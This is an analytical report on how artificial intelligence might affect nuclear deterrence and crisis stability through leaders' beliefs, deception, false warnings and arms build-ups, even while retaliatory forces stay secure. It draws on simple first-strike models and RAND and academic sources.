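# How artificial intelligence could change nuclear deterrence and strategic stability without making retaliatory forces vulnerable

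## What deterrence depends on besides weapons that survive

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading a rival from an attack, or from some other unwanted act, by making the rival expect a nuclear response whose damage would outweigh anything gained. Since the late 1950s, most thinking about deterrence has centered on the requirement that each side be able to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Artificial intelligence has put that ability in doubt again, because software that combines data from satellites, sonar and drones might one day locate weapons that now survive by hiding. But AI could also change deterrence while the weapons stay hidden, by altering what leaders believe about a rival, how much time they have in a crisis, how they show resolve or restraint, and how far they trust automated warnings of an attack.

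### Retaliation, and three ways to defeat it

A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that this capability is the cornerstone of deterrence, since a first strike against a state that has it would be suicidal. The size of an arsenal matters less than how much of it would survive an attack.

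States protect their retaliatory forces (the submarines, mobile missiles, silos and bombers that provide a second strike) in different ways. The United States spreads its weapons over hardened silos, submarines and aircraft. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also move missiles on large trucks. Submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater stops radar almost completely, so hunters depend mostly on low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts. Modern boats are also so quiet that nuclear submarines have occasionally collided under water. According to Winter-Levy, a single boat could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed one boat would gain very little.

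Strategists took about twelve years to work this out. Michael Gerson's chapter in Colby and Gerson's collection *Strategic Stability* (2013) goes back to two books published in 1946. Bernard Brodie argued that atomic bombs chiefly threatened cities, and that the ability to retaliate in kind could avert war. William Borden instead expected a duel between air bases, in which the side that struck first would destroy the other's bombs before they could be used. Both were partly right. In the collection's foreword, Thomas Schelling recalls that a government committee found in 1957 that the American retaliatory force could not count on surviving an attack. Albert Wohlstetter's essay "The Delicate Balance of Terror" then gave strategists terms from physics for the problem, in which a balance is stable if it recovers from a disturbance and delicate if it collapses. The United States kept some bombers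 in the air, dispersed missiles in silos and sent others to sea. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviets were protecting their own forces, because he thought they would consider attacking only if they felt vulnerable.

In the interview, Lalwani set out three ways an attacker can try to defeat retaliation directly. It can find and destroy the forces in a counterforce strike, which is an attack on the other side's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. It can disable the command and control network, so that the surviving weapons never receive an order. Or it can intercept the missiles in flight. Most of the debate about AI and nuclear weapons is about whether AI will make any of these feasible. This report assumes that submarines stay hidden, orders get through, and enough missiles arrive. Leaders may still believe otherwise, and because they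 act on what they believe, a false belief about any of the three is among AI's possible effects.

### What a threat needs besides a weapon

A hidden submarine does not deter anyone by itself. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, draws on Schelling's account of four other requirements. The deterring state must communicate its threat clearly. It must threaten something the adversary values, which requires knowing what that is. The adversary must believe the threat, which depends on visible resolve as well as capability. The state must also reassure the adversary that compliance will avert punishment, because a rival that expects punishment either way has no reason to comply. All four depend on how the adversary perceives the situation.

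Once both sides can retaliate, deterrence depends heavily on resolve. Winter-Levy writes that contests between nuclear states depend less on the balance of power than on a balance of nerves, meaning which side cares more about the issue and will run the greater risk. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's secure ability to retaliate puts firm limits on what Washington can force on Moscow over matters that Moscow considers vital. Neither government knows exactly where those limits lie, so each has to guess in a crisis.

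### Nuclear command and control

Leaders make those guesses with the help of nuclear command and control: the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which they learn of an attack and order nuclear use. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the American network as a patchwork of more than 250 components that grew up over decades and last had a significant upgrade in the 1980s. It has five functions:

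- monitoring the situation
- planning
- supporting the decision itself
- directing the forces, which includes preventing unauthorised use
- keeping the forces trained and ready

The response to a missile attack would run roughly as follows. Infrared satellites detect the missile's heat within minutes of launch. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then pick it up in mid-course and confirm or correct the satellite report. Command posts assess the data and pass it to the president, who consults advisers and decides. If the decision is to launch, coded messages go out to silos, bombers and submarines. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in less than thirty minutes, so everything from the first detection to the order has to happen in that time.

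Cortino and Murphy explain that the network works under an "always/never" rule. Crews must always be able to carry out a presidential order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order. These requirements conflict because whatever makes launching easier and faster in an emergency also makes a mistaken launch easier.

The U.S. Department of Defense considers its nuclear deterrent only as effective as the network that commands it, so disabling that network is one direct way to defeat retaliation. Leaders also rely on the network to judge whether an attack is coming, and it can carry a false report even when every satellite and cable is intact. Cortino and Murphy include AI-enabled deception among the disruptions that the American system has to withstand, along with cyber attack and the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion.

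### Strategic stability, narrow and broad

Governments often use the phrase "strategic stability" but seldom define it. In his chapter of Colby and Gerson, James Acton reports three usages that the American arms negotiator Edward Warner distinguished. The narrowest means that nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or build up a nuclear force. A broader one means that nuclear-armed states are not fighting each other, and the broadest means that a region or the world is at peace. American documents mostly use the narrowest sense. Russian officials also include the conventional balance and much else, and many Chinese writers doubt that the term fits a relationship as unequal as China's with the United States.

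This report uses "strategic stability" in the narrow sense of a condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees reason to strike first. Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first or escalate once a crisis has begun. Acton defines it more narrowly. In his definition, a crisis is stable if fear of an imminent nuclear attack gives neither side a reason, real or perceived, to use nuclear weapons first. Because perceived reasons count, a crisis can be unstable even when every submarine is safe, if someone in charge believes the submarines are vulnerable.

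Acton keeps the definition narrow for a practical reason. Better warning, sturdier communications and forces that are harder to hit all reduce the fear of being struck first, but they do little for a weak state that threatens nuclear use because it would lose a conventional war. Remedies for the two problems may even conflict. Some American strategists want adversaries to worry about a disarming strike because they think worried adversaries start fewer wars, and they accept that this adds some pressure to pre-empt. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, judged that analysts had substantially exaggerated one such conflict, between stability and the protection of allies. The argument never really ended, which is a reason not to assume that governments always want more stability.

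### A simple model of striking first

Suppose that a leader in a crisis has two choices: launch an all-out strike now, or wait. If the rival attacks first, the leader's country loses W. If the leader strikes first, it loses F, the damage that the rival's surviving weapons can still do. The leader puts probability p on an imminent attack. Waiting costs nothing if no attack comes and W if one does, so its expected cost is p × W. Striking costs F, whatever the rival was planning. Striking first therefore pays only if

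p × W > F, or equivalently p > F/W.

When both sides have secure forces, the loss from striking first (F) is nearly as large as the loss from waiting and being attacked (W). If W is 100 and F is 95, striking first reduces the expected loss only when the probability of an attack (p) exceeds 0.95. A leader who is 90 per cent sure that an attack is coming still does better to wait, with an expected loss of 90 against a certain loss of 95. Even a leader who is certain of an attack reduces the loss by only 5 by striking first. If a first strike could destroy most of the rival's weapons and so lower F to 40, the threshold would drop to 0.40, and an ambiguous radar picture might be enough to push p above it.

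The reasoning goes back to Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, written when he was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military. He named the threshold the "critical risk" and wrote it in terms of three payoffs, for no war, for striking first and for being struck first:

critical risk = (no war − strike first) / (no war − struck first).

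Setting these payoffs at 0, −F and −W gives a critical risk of F/W. Ellsberg's main recommendation was to raise the critical risk by protecting retaliatory forces, through means such as submarines and mobile missiles. But he pointed out that deterrence can fail even when peace is much better than striking first, if the expectation of being attacked rises far enough.

AI can change a leader's decision by changing the estimates of p, F and W, which the leader does not observe directly but gets from other people and machines. Warning software that mistakes a harmless event for a missile launch raises the estimate of p. An analysis tool that appears to have located all of a rival's launchers lowers the estimate of F, even if the locations are wrong. A rumour that the rival can now paralyse the command network raises the estimate of W. In each case, the actual forces and the damage a war would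 do stay the same.

Leaders have reacted to such estimates before. Acton recounts that in October 1969, during the border conflict between China and the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put his country's nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet strike, which never came. An alert is far less serious than a launch, but this one shows that p can change because of belief alone, and an alert gives the other side reason to worry.

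This worry can feed on itself, because each side's p depends on what it thinks the other's critical risk is. Ellsberg gave the example of placing unprotected American missiles in Europe. They would have hurt the Soviet Union badly in an American first strike but would not have survived a Soviet one. Being struck first would have become worse for Moscow, lowering its critical risk. Striking first would also have become more attractive to Washington, and Moscow could see that, so its p would have risen as its critical risk fell. Schelling called this loop the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. The loop in Ellsberg's example begins with real missiles, but in principle it could begin with a belief, for instance if one government became convinced that the other trusted a new tracking system, however poor the system was.

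Kent, DeValk and Thaler later put numbers to this comparison in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (1988). They estimated how badly the United States and the Soviet Union, with their arsenals of the time, would fare by striking first and how badly they could fare by waiting. They found no undue instability. They also found that cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability by itself and could reduce it, because the type and basing of the weapons mattered more than the total. The base case of 0.95 is therefore a fair simplification of how analysts judged the late Cold War, though the exact figure is only an illustration.

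### What the model leaves out

The assumption that waiting costs nothing is the most doubtful one. Ellsberg's full formula allows for a peace that is itself bad, and he mentions losses in a limited war, a shift in alliances and uprisings at home as things that could make it so. Write C for what a leader loses by waiting even if no nuclear attack comes. The threshold becomes (F − C)/(W − C). Some illustrative values show how far it can move while the forces on both sides remain secure in fact:

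| What the leader believes | F | W | C | Strikes if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides can retaliate, and waiting is free | 95 | 100 | 0 | 0.95 |
| A first strike would nearly disarm the rival (false) | 40 | 100 | 0 | 0.40 |
| An attack would also cut off all command (false) | 95 | 150 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Waiting means losing a conventional war | 95 | 100 | 80 | 0.75 |
| Waiting means losing nearly everything | 95 | 100 | 90 | 0.50 |

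If C reaches 95, the threshold is zero, so the leader has nothing to lose by striking and the other side's secure forces no longer deter. The last two rows do not depend on a mistake about anyone's submarines, so they count against the view that survivable weapons are enough for deterrence.

In the model, states also have only two choices. Acton thinks a frightened state is much more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt a disarming strike. He notes that only Russia has anything close to the forces needed for a disarming strike against the United States. States can also raise their alert level or disperse their missiles. They can adopt launch on warning, which means launching when sensors report incoming missiles, before those missiles land, or pre-delegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under set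 conditions. Launch on warning and pre-delegation protect against a surprise attack, but they also make it easier for a false report to start a war.

The model assumes a leader who calculates calmly and alone. Davis, also at RAND, thought that analysts gave the vulnerability of forces too much prominence compared with fear, fatalism and misperception. He wrote short scenarios that ended in a first strike and checked the reasoning in them against research on human judgement. Most involved desperate leaders who believed that total war was inevitable, that the enemy would surely go first, and that going first was their only chance, however small. Leaders in that state would fix on the worst case of an option they disliked, or on the best case of one they were grasping at, rather than weigh average outcomes. Davis acknowledged that nobody can validate models like his against real nuclear decisions,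 so his scenarios are evidence of what is plausible but not of how often it would happen. He also identified restraints on a first strike, such as political leaders who are seldom overawed by technical calculations and staffs who slow down rash judgements.

People other than the leader can also start a nuclear war. Ellsberg listed impulsive behaviour, poor coordination and unauthorised acts by subordinates among the ways deterrence might fail even when the calculation favoured waiting. He expected these to become less likely as the advantage of waiting over striking grew, because governments that have much to lose from a mistake take more care to avoid one. This is an argument for secure forces, but it depends on the government knowing where mistakes are likely to come from, which is harder with new technology.

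The model can still be useful. Ellsberg himself called it a machine for asking questions and did not claim that it could answer them. Acton defends the idea of stability but separates it from the equations that people have used to measure it. Those equations included things that were easy to count, such as silos and missile accuracy. They left out much of what AI might change, including bad advice and poor communication.

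### The disagreement about AI

In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist argues that AI could greatly affect deterrence and strategic stability even if it does not make retaliatory forces vulnerable. He expects AI to be at least as useful for hiding and deceiving as for finding, so leaders may become less certain about each other.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, takes the opposing view that AI's effect on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capability, since states that trust their ability to retaliate have less reason to take risks with AI. On this view, secure forces have two effects in the model: they keep the threshold near 0.95, and they make governments careful enough that p rarely approaches it. The second effect is harder to establish because it depends on what leaders believe and how their organisations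 behave under pressure, which cannot be determined by counting submarines.

AI could bear on it through several channels:

- false beliefs that forces, command networks or missiles in flight are vulnerable, which distort the estimates of F and W
- hiding and deception, which make a rival's forces and intentions harder to read
- the expectation that a rival will soon pull ahead, which can make preventive war (war begun now because a state expects to be weaker later) look attractive
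- false warnings and forged evidence, which raise p, and the readiness of people to trust a machine too much or too little
- faster conventional war, which leaves less time to decide and can make waiting look costly
- signals of resolve and restraint, which a rival may misread when machines carry out part of the action
- advice from language models, which researchers have begun to test in simulated nuclear crises

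## Believing that forces are vulnerable when they are not

No government can observe directly whether its submarines would survive an attack. It relies on estimates from its navy, scientists and intelligence services, and those estimates can be wrong. The argument that AI could weaken deterrence in this way, while every retaliatory weapon stays secure, has four steps:

1. Leaders act on what they believe about each side's forces.
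2. Outsiders have trouble observing an AI capability, testing it, or showing that it does not exist.
3. A state with a real advantage has reason to hide it, and a state without one has reason to pretend.
4. False beliefs about who could disarm whom can therefore arise, and little happens to correct them.

Geist and Lohn (2018) made an early version of this argument in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, after three RAND workshops in May and June 2017. At each workshop, 15 to 19 people, including nuclear specialists, AI researchers and officials, discussed what AI might do to nuclear security by 2040. Geist and Lohn concluded that a system for tracking and targeting a rival's launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and they thought a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does.

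Participants in the 2017 workshops broadly agreed that advanced AI could seriously damage strategic stability, but disagreed about how. The "complacents", as Geist and Lohn call them, thought the technical tasks were too hard for AI to matter much. The "alarmists" thought that a tracking system that merely appeared effective could push a rival towards a first strike or a larger arsenal. The "subversionists" expected adversaries to find ways of fooling such systems, which might calm a rival or embolden it. The workshops are evidence that informed people found the argument plausible, but they did not test how a leader would react.

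The claim that leaders act on beliefs is the least controversial part of the argument. In 1969, for example, China went on alert for a Soviet strike that never came. Davis observes that technical calculations seldom overawe political leaders. This limits the claim a little, since a leader may ignore a frightening briefing, but may also ignore a reassuring one.

### What outsiders can see

Software is harder to observe than a missile, which needs test flights and launchers that satellites can photograph. In the 80,000 Hours interview with Lalwani, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, said that rivals might not notice if a state used AI to get more out of the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects. They would notice if it covered the ocean with sensors or built a huge missile defence, and they would have time to respond. Horowitz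 points to a similar problem with autonomous weapons, because an outsider cannot see how autonomous they are.

An attacker that finds a weapon must still destroy it, however, and that step is easier to assess. Geist and Lohn describe a RAND model of an attack on mobile missile launchers. A launcher keeps moving while the attacker's weapon is in flight, so the attacker has to cover the whole area the launcher could have reached. With submarine-launched missiles that arrive in ten minutes, this takes three W88 warheads (475 kilotons each) or five of the smaller W76 (100 kilotons each) per launcher, so attacking a hundred launchers would take 300 to 500 warheads. Accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby could destroy each launcher with one or two warheads, but the attacker would have to bring them close first.

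A state that worries about its launchers can therefore watch for such forces around its borders. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep those forces at a distance. Such agreements would only partly reassure Russia or China, because the United States already keeps hundreds of warheads at sea.

Neither side could establish by testing whether retaliatory forces are vulnerable. A navy can find out in peacetime whether it can follow a particular submarine, but it cannot rehearse finding and destroying all of a rival's forces at once. Winter-Levy makes the same point about malware meant for a nuclear command network. Trying it on the real network could look like the start of an attack, so the attacker has to practise on a model, and secrecy limits how accurate the model can be.

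Outsiders may learn little about an AI capability even when its owners announce it. In an example unrelated to nuclear command, the American AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement in December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

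The American government had already issued two notices about the findings three days earlier. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*, from the news site The Rupture Brief (2026), reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. In a joint notice, the NSA and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings rattled markets.

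A foreign government could not have told from these notices which of its own systems were at risk, so it had to trust the reassurance or assume the worst. The companies wanted to reassure people, whereas a military that had learned to locate submarines would probably say nothing.

### Hiding an advantage, or inventing one

Some military capabilities work only while they stay secret. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, give the example of the United States tracking Soviet missile submarines. It was very good at this in the 1960s but kept the ability secret, because the Soviet navy could respond by making its submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told Moscow, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability. An AI system that had found a pattern in a rival's movements would have the same weakness, since a rival that learned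 of it could change the pattern.

A secret capability does nothing for deterrence. Its owner can claim to have it, but Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), expect a rival to disbelieve a claim made without proof, and demonstrating the capability may reveal how it works. They find that states in a long peacetime competition are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and if the rival may struggle to counter it. They note that when a state reveals nothing, its adversaries remain unaware of the real balance of power.

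Governments can also reveal part of the truth. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently fed the Soviet Union misleading information about stealth aircraft in the 1980s. Moscow learned that stealth worked but not enough about how, and in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's research, Holmes (2020) therefore argues that disclosure need not be all or nothing. He also recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War warships. Soviet ships carried their missiles and antennas on deck and looked invincible, while American ships kept better weapons inside the hull and looked weaker. In peacetime, even specialists could not be sure what was inside these "black boxes", as Luttwak called them.

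A state might exaggerate its ability to find nuclear weapons to gain leverage in a crisis. Geist and Lohn think a rival who fears such an ability may give way before anyone has made a threat. States can also disclose information to make a competitor waste money. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken describes states that do this by provoking a competitor to spend on defences against something it only partly understands.

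Recent claims about submarines are hard to judge for this reason. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a Chinese plan for sensors in five layers, from the seabed to space. They quote Chinese state media saying that one naval exercise with Russia aimed to leave deep-diving submarines nowhere to hide. A newspaper article on Australia's planned submarines, *Billion-dollar coffins?*, mentions a stream of announcements about detection technology, many speculative and most from China. China may well be building what it describes, but it would also benefit if Australians came to doubt an expensive submarine programme.

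Not all of these incentives lead to false fear. Hiding an advantage makes a rival too confident, as the Soviets were about their submarines in the 1960s. If rivals discount boasts, an invented advantage may fool nobody. A state that boasts it can disarm its rival also gives that rival a reason to build more weapons. The safer conclusion is that rivals learn little from either silence or boasting, so a government inclined to assume the worst will find little evidence to the contrary.

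### Whether leaders would know the physical limits

Much of what protects retaliatory forces is public knowledge. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that most underwater drones have little endurance, that a rival could sabotage sensors in contested waters, and that an attacker would have to locate every submarine at the same time. Crews can hide mobile launchers under netting or bridges, move them at night and mix them with decoys. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, examined the technologies that people expect to expose submarines and found that only AI for processing passive sonar, which listens for a submarine without sending out a pulse, could improve detection. Sanchez judged the gains evolutionary. On this assessment, a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

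A navy can also test its sensors on its own submarines, so naval officers should have a fair idea of how hard they are to find. Presidents and prime ministers have to learn this from advisers, who may disagree. At RAND's second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could let a state track and target retaliatory forces. Another group disagreed, expecting that states would be able to fool the tracking systems. That group included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes that another cannot tell from the real thing. Only 19 people took part, so the split may not be typical. But the nuclear specialists were more impressed by AI, which fits Winter-Levy's remark that such specialists do not always follow its latest developments.

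Secrecy can also mislead a government about its own capabilities. Green and Long write that very few American officials have a full picture of the country's secret programmes. Even in classified war games, many players learn only that a capability exists and must trust that it will work. One American war-gamer called this "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that a completely secret weapon may perform badly when it is needed, because nobody has practised with it in realistic conditions. A president who first hears about a tracking system during a crisis would have little basis for judging it.

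AI's successes in other fields might also make leaders less likely to believe scientists who say that submarines remain hard to find. A leader who has just heard that AI helped to find flaws in widely used cryptography may wonder whether it will help to find submarines next. A worried leader could easily make this comparison, but it is a poor one, because reasoning alone can uncover a mathematical weakness, whereas a tracking system needs a signal that its sensors can pick up.

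### Wrongly believing that a first strike would work

Suppose a leader's advisers wrongly say that AI can now find nearly all of a rival's weapons. Believing them lowers the leader's estimate of F, the loss from striking first, from 95 to 40. With W still at 100, the leader would now strike if the probability of an attack (p) exceeded 0.40 instead of 0.95.

If p is 0.5, the expected loss from waiting is 50, and striking appears to reduce the loss by 10. But the tracking does not work, so the rival's weapons survive. By acting on the false belief, the leader has exchanged an expected loss of 50 for a nearly certain loss of 95.

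Few leaders would believe such advice completely. Write q for the leader's confidence that the tracking works. The expected loss from striking is then

40q + 95(1 − q) = 95 − 55q,

and the threshold is this figure divided by 100. A leader who gives the system an even chance of working strikes only if p is above about 0.68. At 90 per cent confidence the threshold is about 0.46. Partial belief is therefore enough to lower the threshold, but a leader needs a good deal of it before an ambiguous crisis becomes a reason to attack.

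High confidence would also be hard to justify. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and a system has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of finding all ten is about 60 per cent. Missing even one would make the attack a disaster. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept a claim that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, or that he would be sure enough to act on it. Winter-Levy mentions that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders did not think the public would tolerate an attack.

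In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, Sethi (2026) warns that a false belief in superior AI could make a state more willing to use it, and that a state whose doctrine allows first use could miscalculate badly. But Sethi reaches a similar judgement, that the foundation of deterrence remains intact because no attacker can ever rule out retaliation.

It is easier to imagine a leader who half believes in the tracking system and, without necessarily intending to strike, takes a harder line in a dispute because they expect the rival to back down. But if the rival knows its submarines are safe, it has no reason to back down, and both governments may then go further than they meant to.

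### Wrongly believing that one's own forces are exposed

The opposite mistake is to believe that a rival's AI can find one's own weapons when it cannot. For the state that makes this mistake, F, the loss from striking first, stays at 95 because the rival's forces are as secure as ever. W may rise, because an attack that destroyed the state's means of retaliation would leave it helpless against further demands. If W rises from 100 to 120, the threshold falls from 0.95 to about 0.79.

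The estimate of p probably changes more. A state that thinks its rival would lose only 40 by striking will expect an attack at a much lower level of tension. Even so, an all-out first strike is a bad choice for most values of p. At p = 0.6, the expected loss is 72 from waiting and 95 from striking. The alarmists' prediction of a pre-emptive strike therefore holds only if a leader is nearly certain of being attacked or has stopped weighing expected losses. A frightened state is more likely to raise its alert level, disperse its forces, or adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation.

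A government could make this mistake on much weaker evidence than it would need to believe, wrongly, that a first strike would work. Suppose both governments think the tracking system has a one in five chance of working. That is far below the potential attacker's threshold of 0.84, so the attacker remains deterred. The other government faces a one in five chance of losing its ability to retaliate, and its defence ministry would probably respond. Sethi's argument that uncertainty protects deterrence is sound for the attacker, but the same uncertainty gives the defender a reason to take precautions.

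Those precautions can then alarm the attacker. If its officials know that their tracking system is poor, they may see no defensive reason for a rival to disperse its missiles, and may take the dispersal as preparation for an attack. Their estimate of p then rises too, and a mistaken belief has set off what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

Differences in how governments think about deterrence make such misreadings more likely. Winter-Levy explains that the United States has long pursued damage limitation, the ability to destroy many of an enemy's nuclear weapons so that fewer reach American cities. Most academic specialists think this makes little sense against a large arsenal, because even a tenth of Russia's weapons would be devastating. Supporters reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so better tracking is worth having even if it can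 never disarm Russia completely. But the ability to limit damage looks to Russian planners much like a first-strike capability.

Geist and Lohn give a similar example. The United States wants to be able to track the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power, while Russia and China fear that the same technology could mature into a threat to their own more sophisticated forces. Geist and Lohn also describe a heated debate in the Russian military press about how vulnerable the country's forces are. They note that Russian analysts tend to assume that present and future American capabilities pose a dire threat.

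Western observers can misread Russian weapons in turn. In November 2015, Russian television briefly showed a slide prepared for President Vladimir Putin about Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone now called Poseidon. Most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate. The drone would cross the ocean by itself and explode a very large warhead on the American coast. Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon, but Geist and Lohn think the Russians probably conceived it as a last resort for retaliating after an American first strike.

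This account of Russian and Chinese fears comes from American analysts, who write only that both states "appear to believe" that the United States is using AI to threaten their forces. A slide on Russian television is closer to an official statement, but foreign governments were probably among its intended viewers. Military officials who want money for new weapons also have reason to overstate a threat. The fears are plausible for states that rely heavily on mobile missiles, but it is uncertain how strongly either government holds them.

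### If AI weakens confidence itself

Horowitz thinks states confident in their second-strike capability take fewer risks with AI. AI may offer speed or endurance but reduce reliability, and a state that already trusts its ability to retaliate has little need to accept that trade-off. He points out that senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear tasks. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers that carry nuclear weapons. North Korea, and even Pakistan, might find automation more tempting because they see themselves as vulnerable.

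Horowitz calls this an empirical question that the coming years will help to answer, and his examples don't settle it. He links Russia's interest to its weakness in conventional forces, which is different from doubting that its missiles would survive. He also suggests that autocratic leaders may prefer machines because they distrust their own soldiers. That would explain the Russian and North Korean cases whether or not either state doubts its second-strike capability.

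The thesis is about states' confidence in their retaliatory forces, which can fall even while those forces stay hidden. Suppose Russia wrongly came to believe that American AI could find its mobile missiles. By Horowitz's reasoning, Russia would become more willing to field uncrewed nuclear weapons or to automate parts of its response. The United States would then have more reason to worry about accidents, even though Russia's ability to retaliate had not changed. Insecure states would most need an agreement that keeps humans in control of nuclear launches, but Horowitz expects them to be less willing to sign one because they would value an automatic response more.

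His disagreement with Geist is therefore largely about how easily AI can shake a state's confidence in its forces. The United States' confidence should be difficult to shake because it has many submarines and open access to two oceans. A state with a small arsenal, or one that depends on mobile launchers, has more reason to doubt that its forces would survive. AI could also increase confidence in some cases. Horowitz mentions uncrewed vessels or aircraft that could stay out for months, which might make a small nuclear force harder to destroy.

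### Building more weapons

Over a longer period, a state that doubts its forces will survive can build more weapons or find other ways to deliver them. Geist and Lohn warn that this can happen even when the feared technology does not work, and give missile defence as a precedent. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost 3.5 trillion dollars over twenty years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but could not stop an attack by an arsenal the size of Russia's. Geist and Lohn nevertheless see Russia's Status-6 nuclear torpedo as partly a response to its worries about American missile defence.

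Around 2000, Russia planned to rely on mobile land-based missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. Geist and Lohn write that anxiety about threats to the mobile missiles seems to have changed this plan. Russia is now investing in the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile with several warheads. The silo would be unlikely to survive an attack without the active defences that Russia hopes to place around it, so Russia's leaders would be under pressure to launch while an attack was under way.

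A build-up can make a first strike more or less attractive, depending on what a state builds. Additional submarines raise the loss (F) that an attacker would expect after striking first. A silo missile does so only if it survives or its owner launches it in time. It is also a tempting target, because an attacker that aims two warheads at a missile carrying ten can destroy ten warheads by using only two. A state that built such missiles because it wrongly thought its mobile launchers were vulnerable could therefore make its forces more vulnerable.

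Other precautions also have drawbacks. Winter-Levy lists driving mobile launchers faster, which leads to more accidents, and communicating less with forces in the field for fear of interception. Adding warheads and decoys is expensive and increases hostility between the two sides. Sethi expects each countermeasure to contribute to a new security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself makes another feel less safe.

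It is hard to tell how much AI has contributed to current nuclear build-ups. In his Arms Control Association editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals to close "perceived nuclear deterrence gaps". He treats AI as an additional danger but does not say it caused the upgrades. Russia unveiled Status-6 in 2015, before most of the recent progress in AI, so its fears clearly did not begin with that progress.

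The subversionists at RAND's workshops pointed out that small, deliberate changes to what a machine-learning system observes can make it fail badly. If a state is sure it can fool a rival's tracking system this way, it may regain confidence in its existing forces without building new weapons.

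## Hiding, deception and uncertainty about everything else

Edward Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* is mainly about fooling a rival's sensors. It argues that AI cannot show military planners everything on a battlefield, partly because the other side influences what the sensors detect. Planners have hoped for decades that computers would give them this complete view, and many writers on nuclear weapons now expect AI to provide it. If Geist is right, retaliatory forces can stay hidden, but leaders will also find it harder to tell what a rival is doing with its forces.

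The book's second chapter traces the hope back to SAGE, a computerised air-defence network that the United States built in the 1950s. The 1991 Gulf War strengthened it, because American-led forces with precision weapons and modern surveillance drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait within a hundred hours of starting their ground attack. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that it would become possible in the first quarter of the 21st century to track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. That period has ended, and no military can do this. *Transcending the fog of war* quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, who still expect that militaries will have great difficulty hiding from or surprising one another.

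NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999 was an early disappointment in the search for hidden ground forces. RAND's *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* describes how Serb troops entered villages in small groups at night, then dispersed into the woods or mixed with civilians. Sensors and software have improved greatly since then, so old failures do not show that new systems will fail too. Geist therefore drew on theoretical computer science for an argument that did not depend on the quality of the equipment.

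### Why more data may not be enough

A sensor detects a patch of heat, a radar echo or a burst of radio, and someone has to infer whether a missile launcher or something else produced it. Engineers use the term "information fusion" for combining such readings into one picture. It requires reasoning under uncertainty because many different arrangements of real forces, decoys and civilian traffic could produce the same readings.

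Herbert Lin, a Stanford University scholar who reviewed Geist's book for the Arms Control Association in 2025, finds two arguments in it against the idea that more sensors will solve this problem. One is that the reports may be wrong. An enemy may have planted them, an instrument may be faulty, or the meteorologists may be drunk, to use one of Geist's examples. To use such reports, an analyst needs a theory of which ones to discount. Lin points out that this theory has to come from outside the reports, because any data that might support it would also be of doubtful quality, so adding sensors does not improve the theory.

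The other argument concerns computation. Suppose a satellite photographs ten similar trucks, then photographs ten trucks in the same area an hour later. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks across the two pictures, but software can find the best match quickly without trying them all. A third picture raises the number of combinations to about 13 trillion and makes the problem what computer scientists call NP-hard. No known method is sure to find the best combination in a reasonable time as the number of trucks grows. An additional picture can rule out some wrong answers, but it also makes the search larger, and the answer is useless if it arrives after the launchers have moved.

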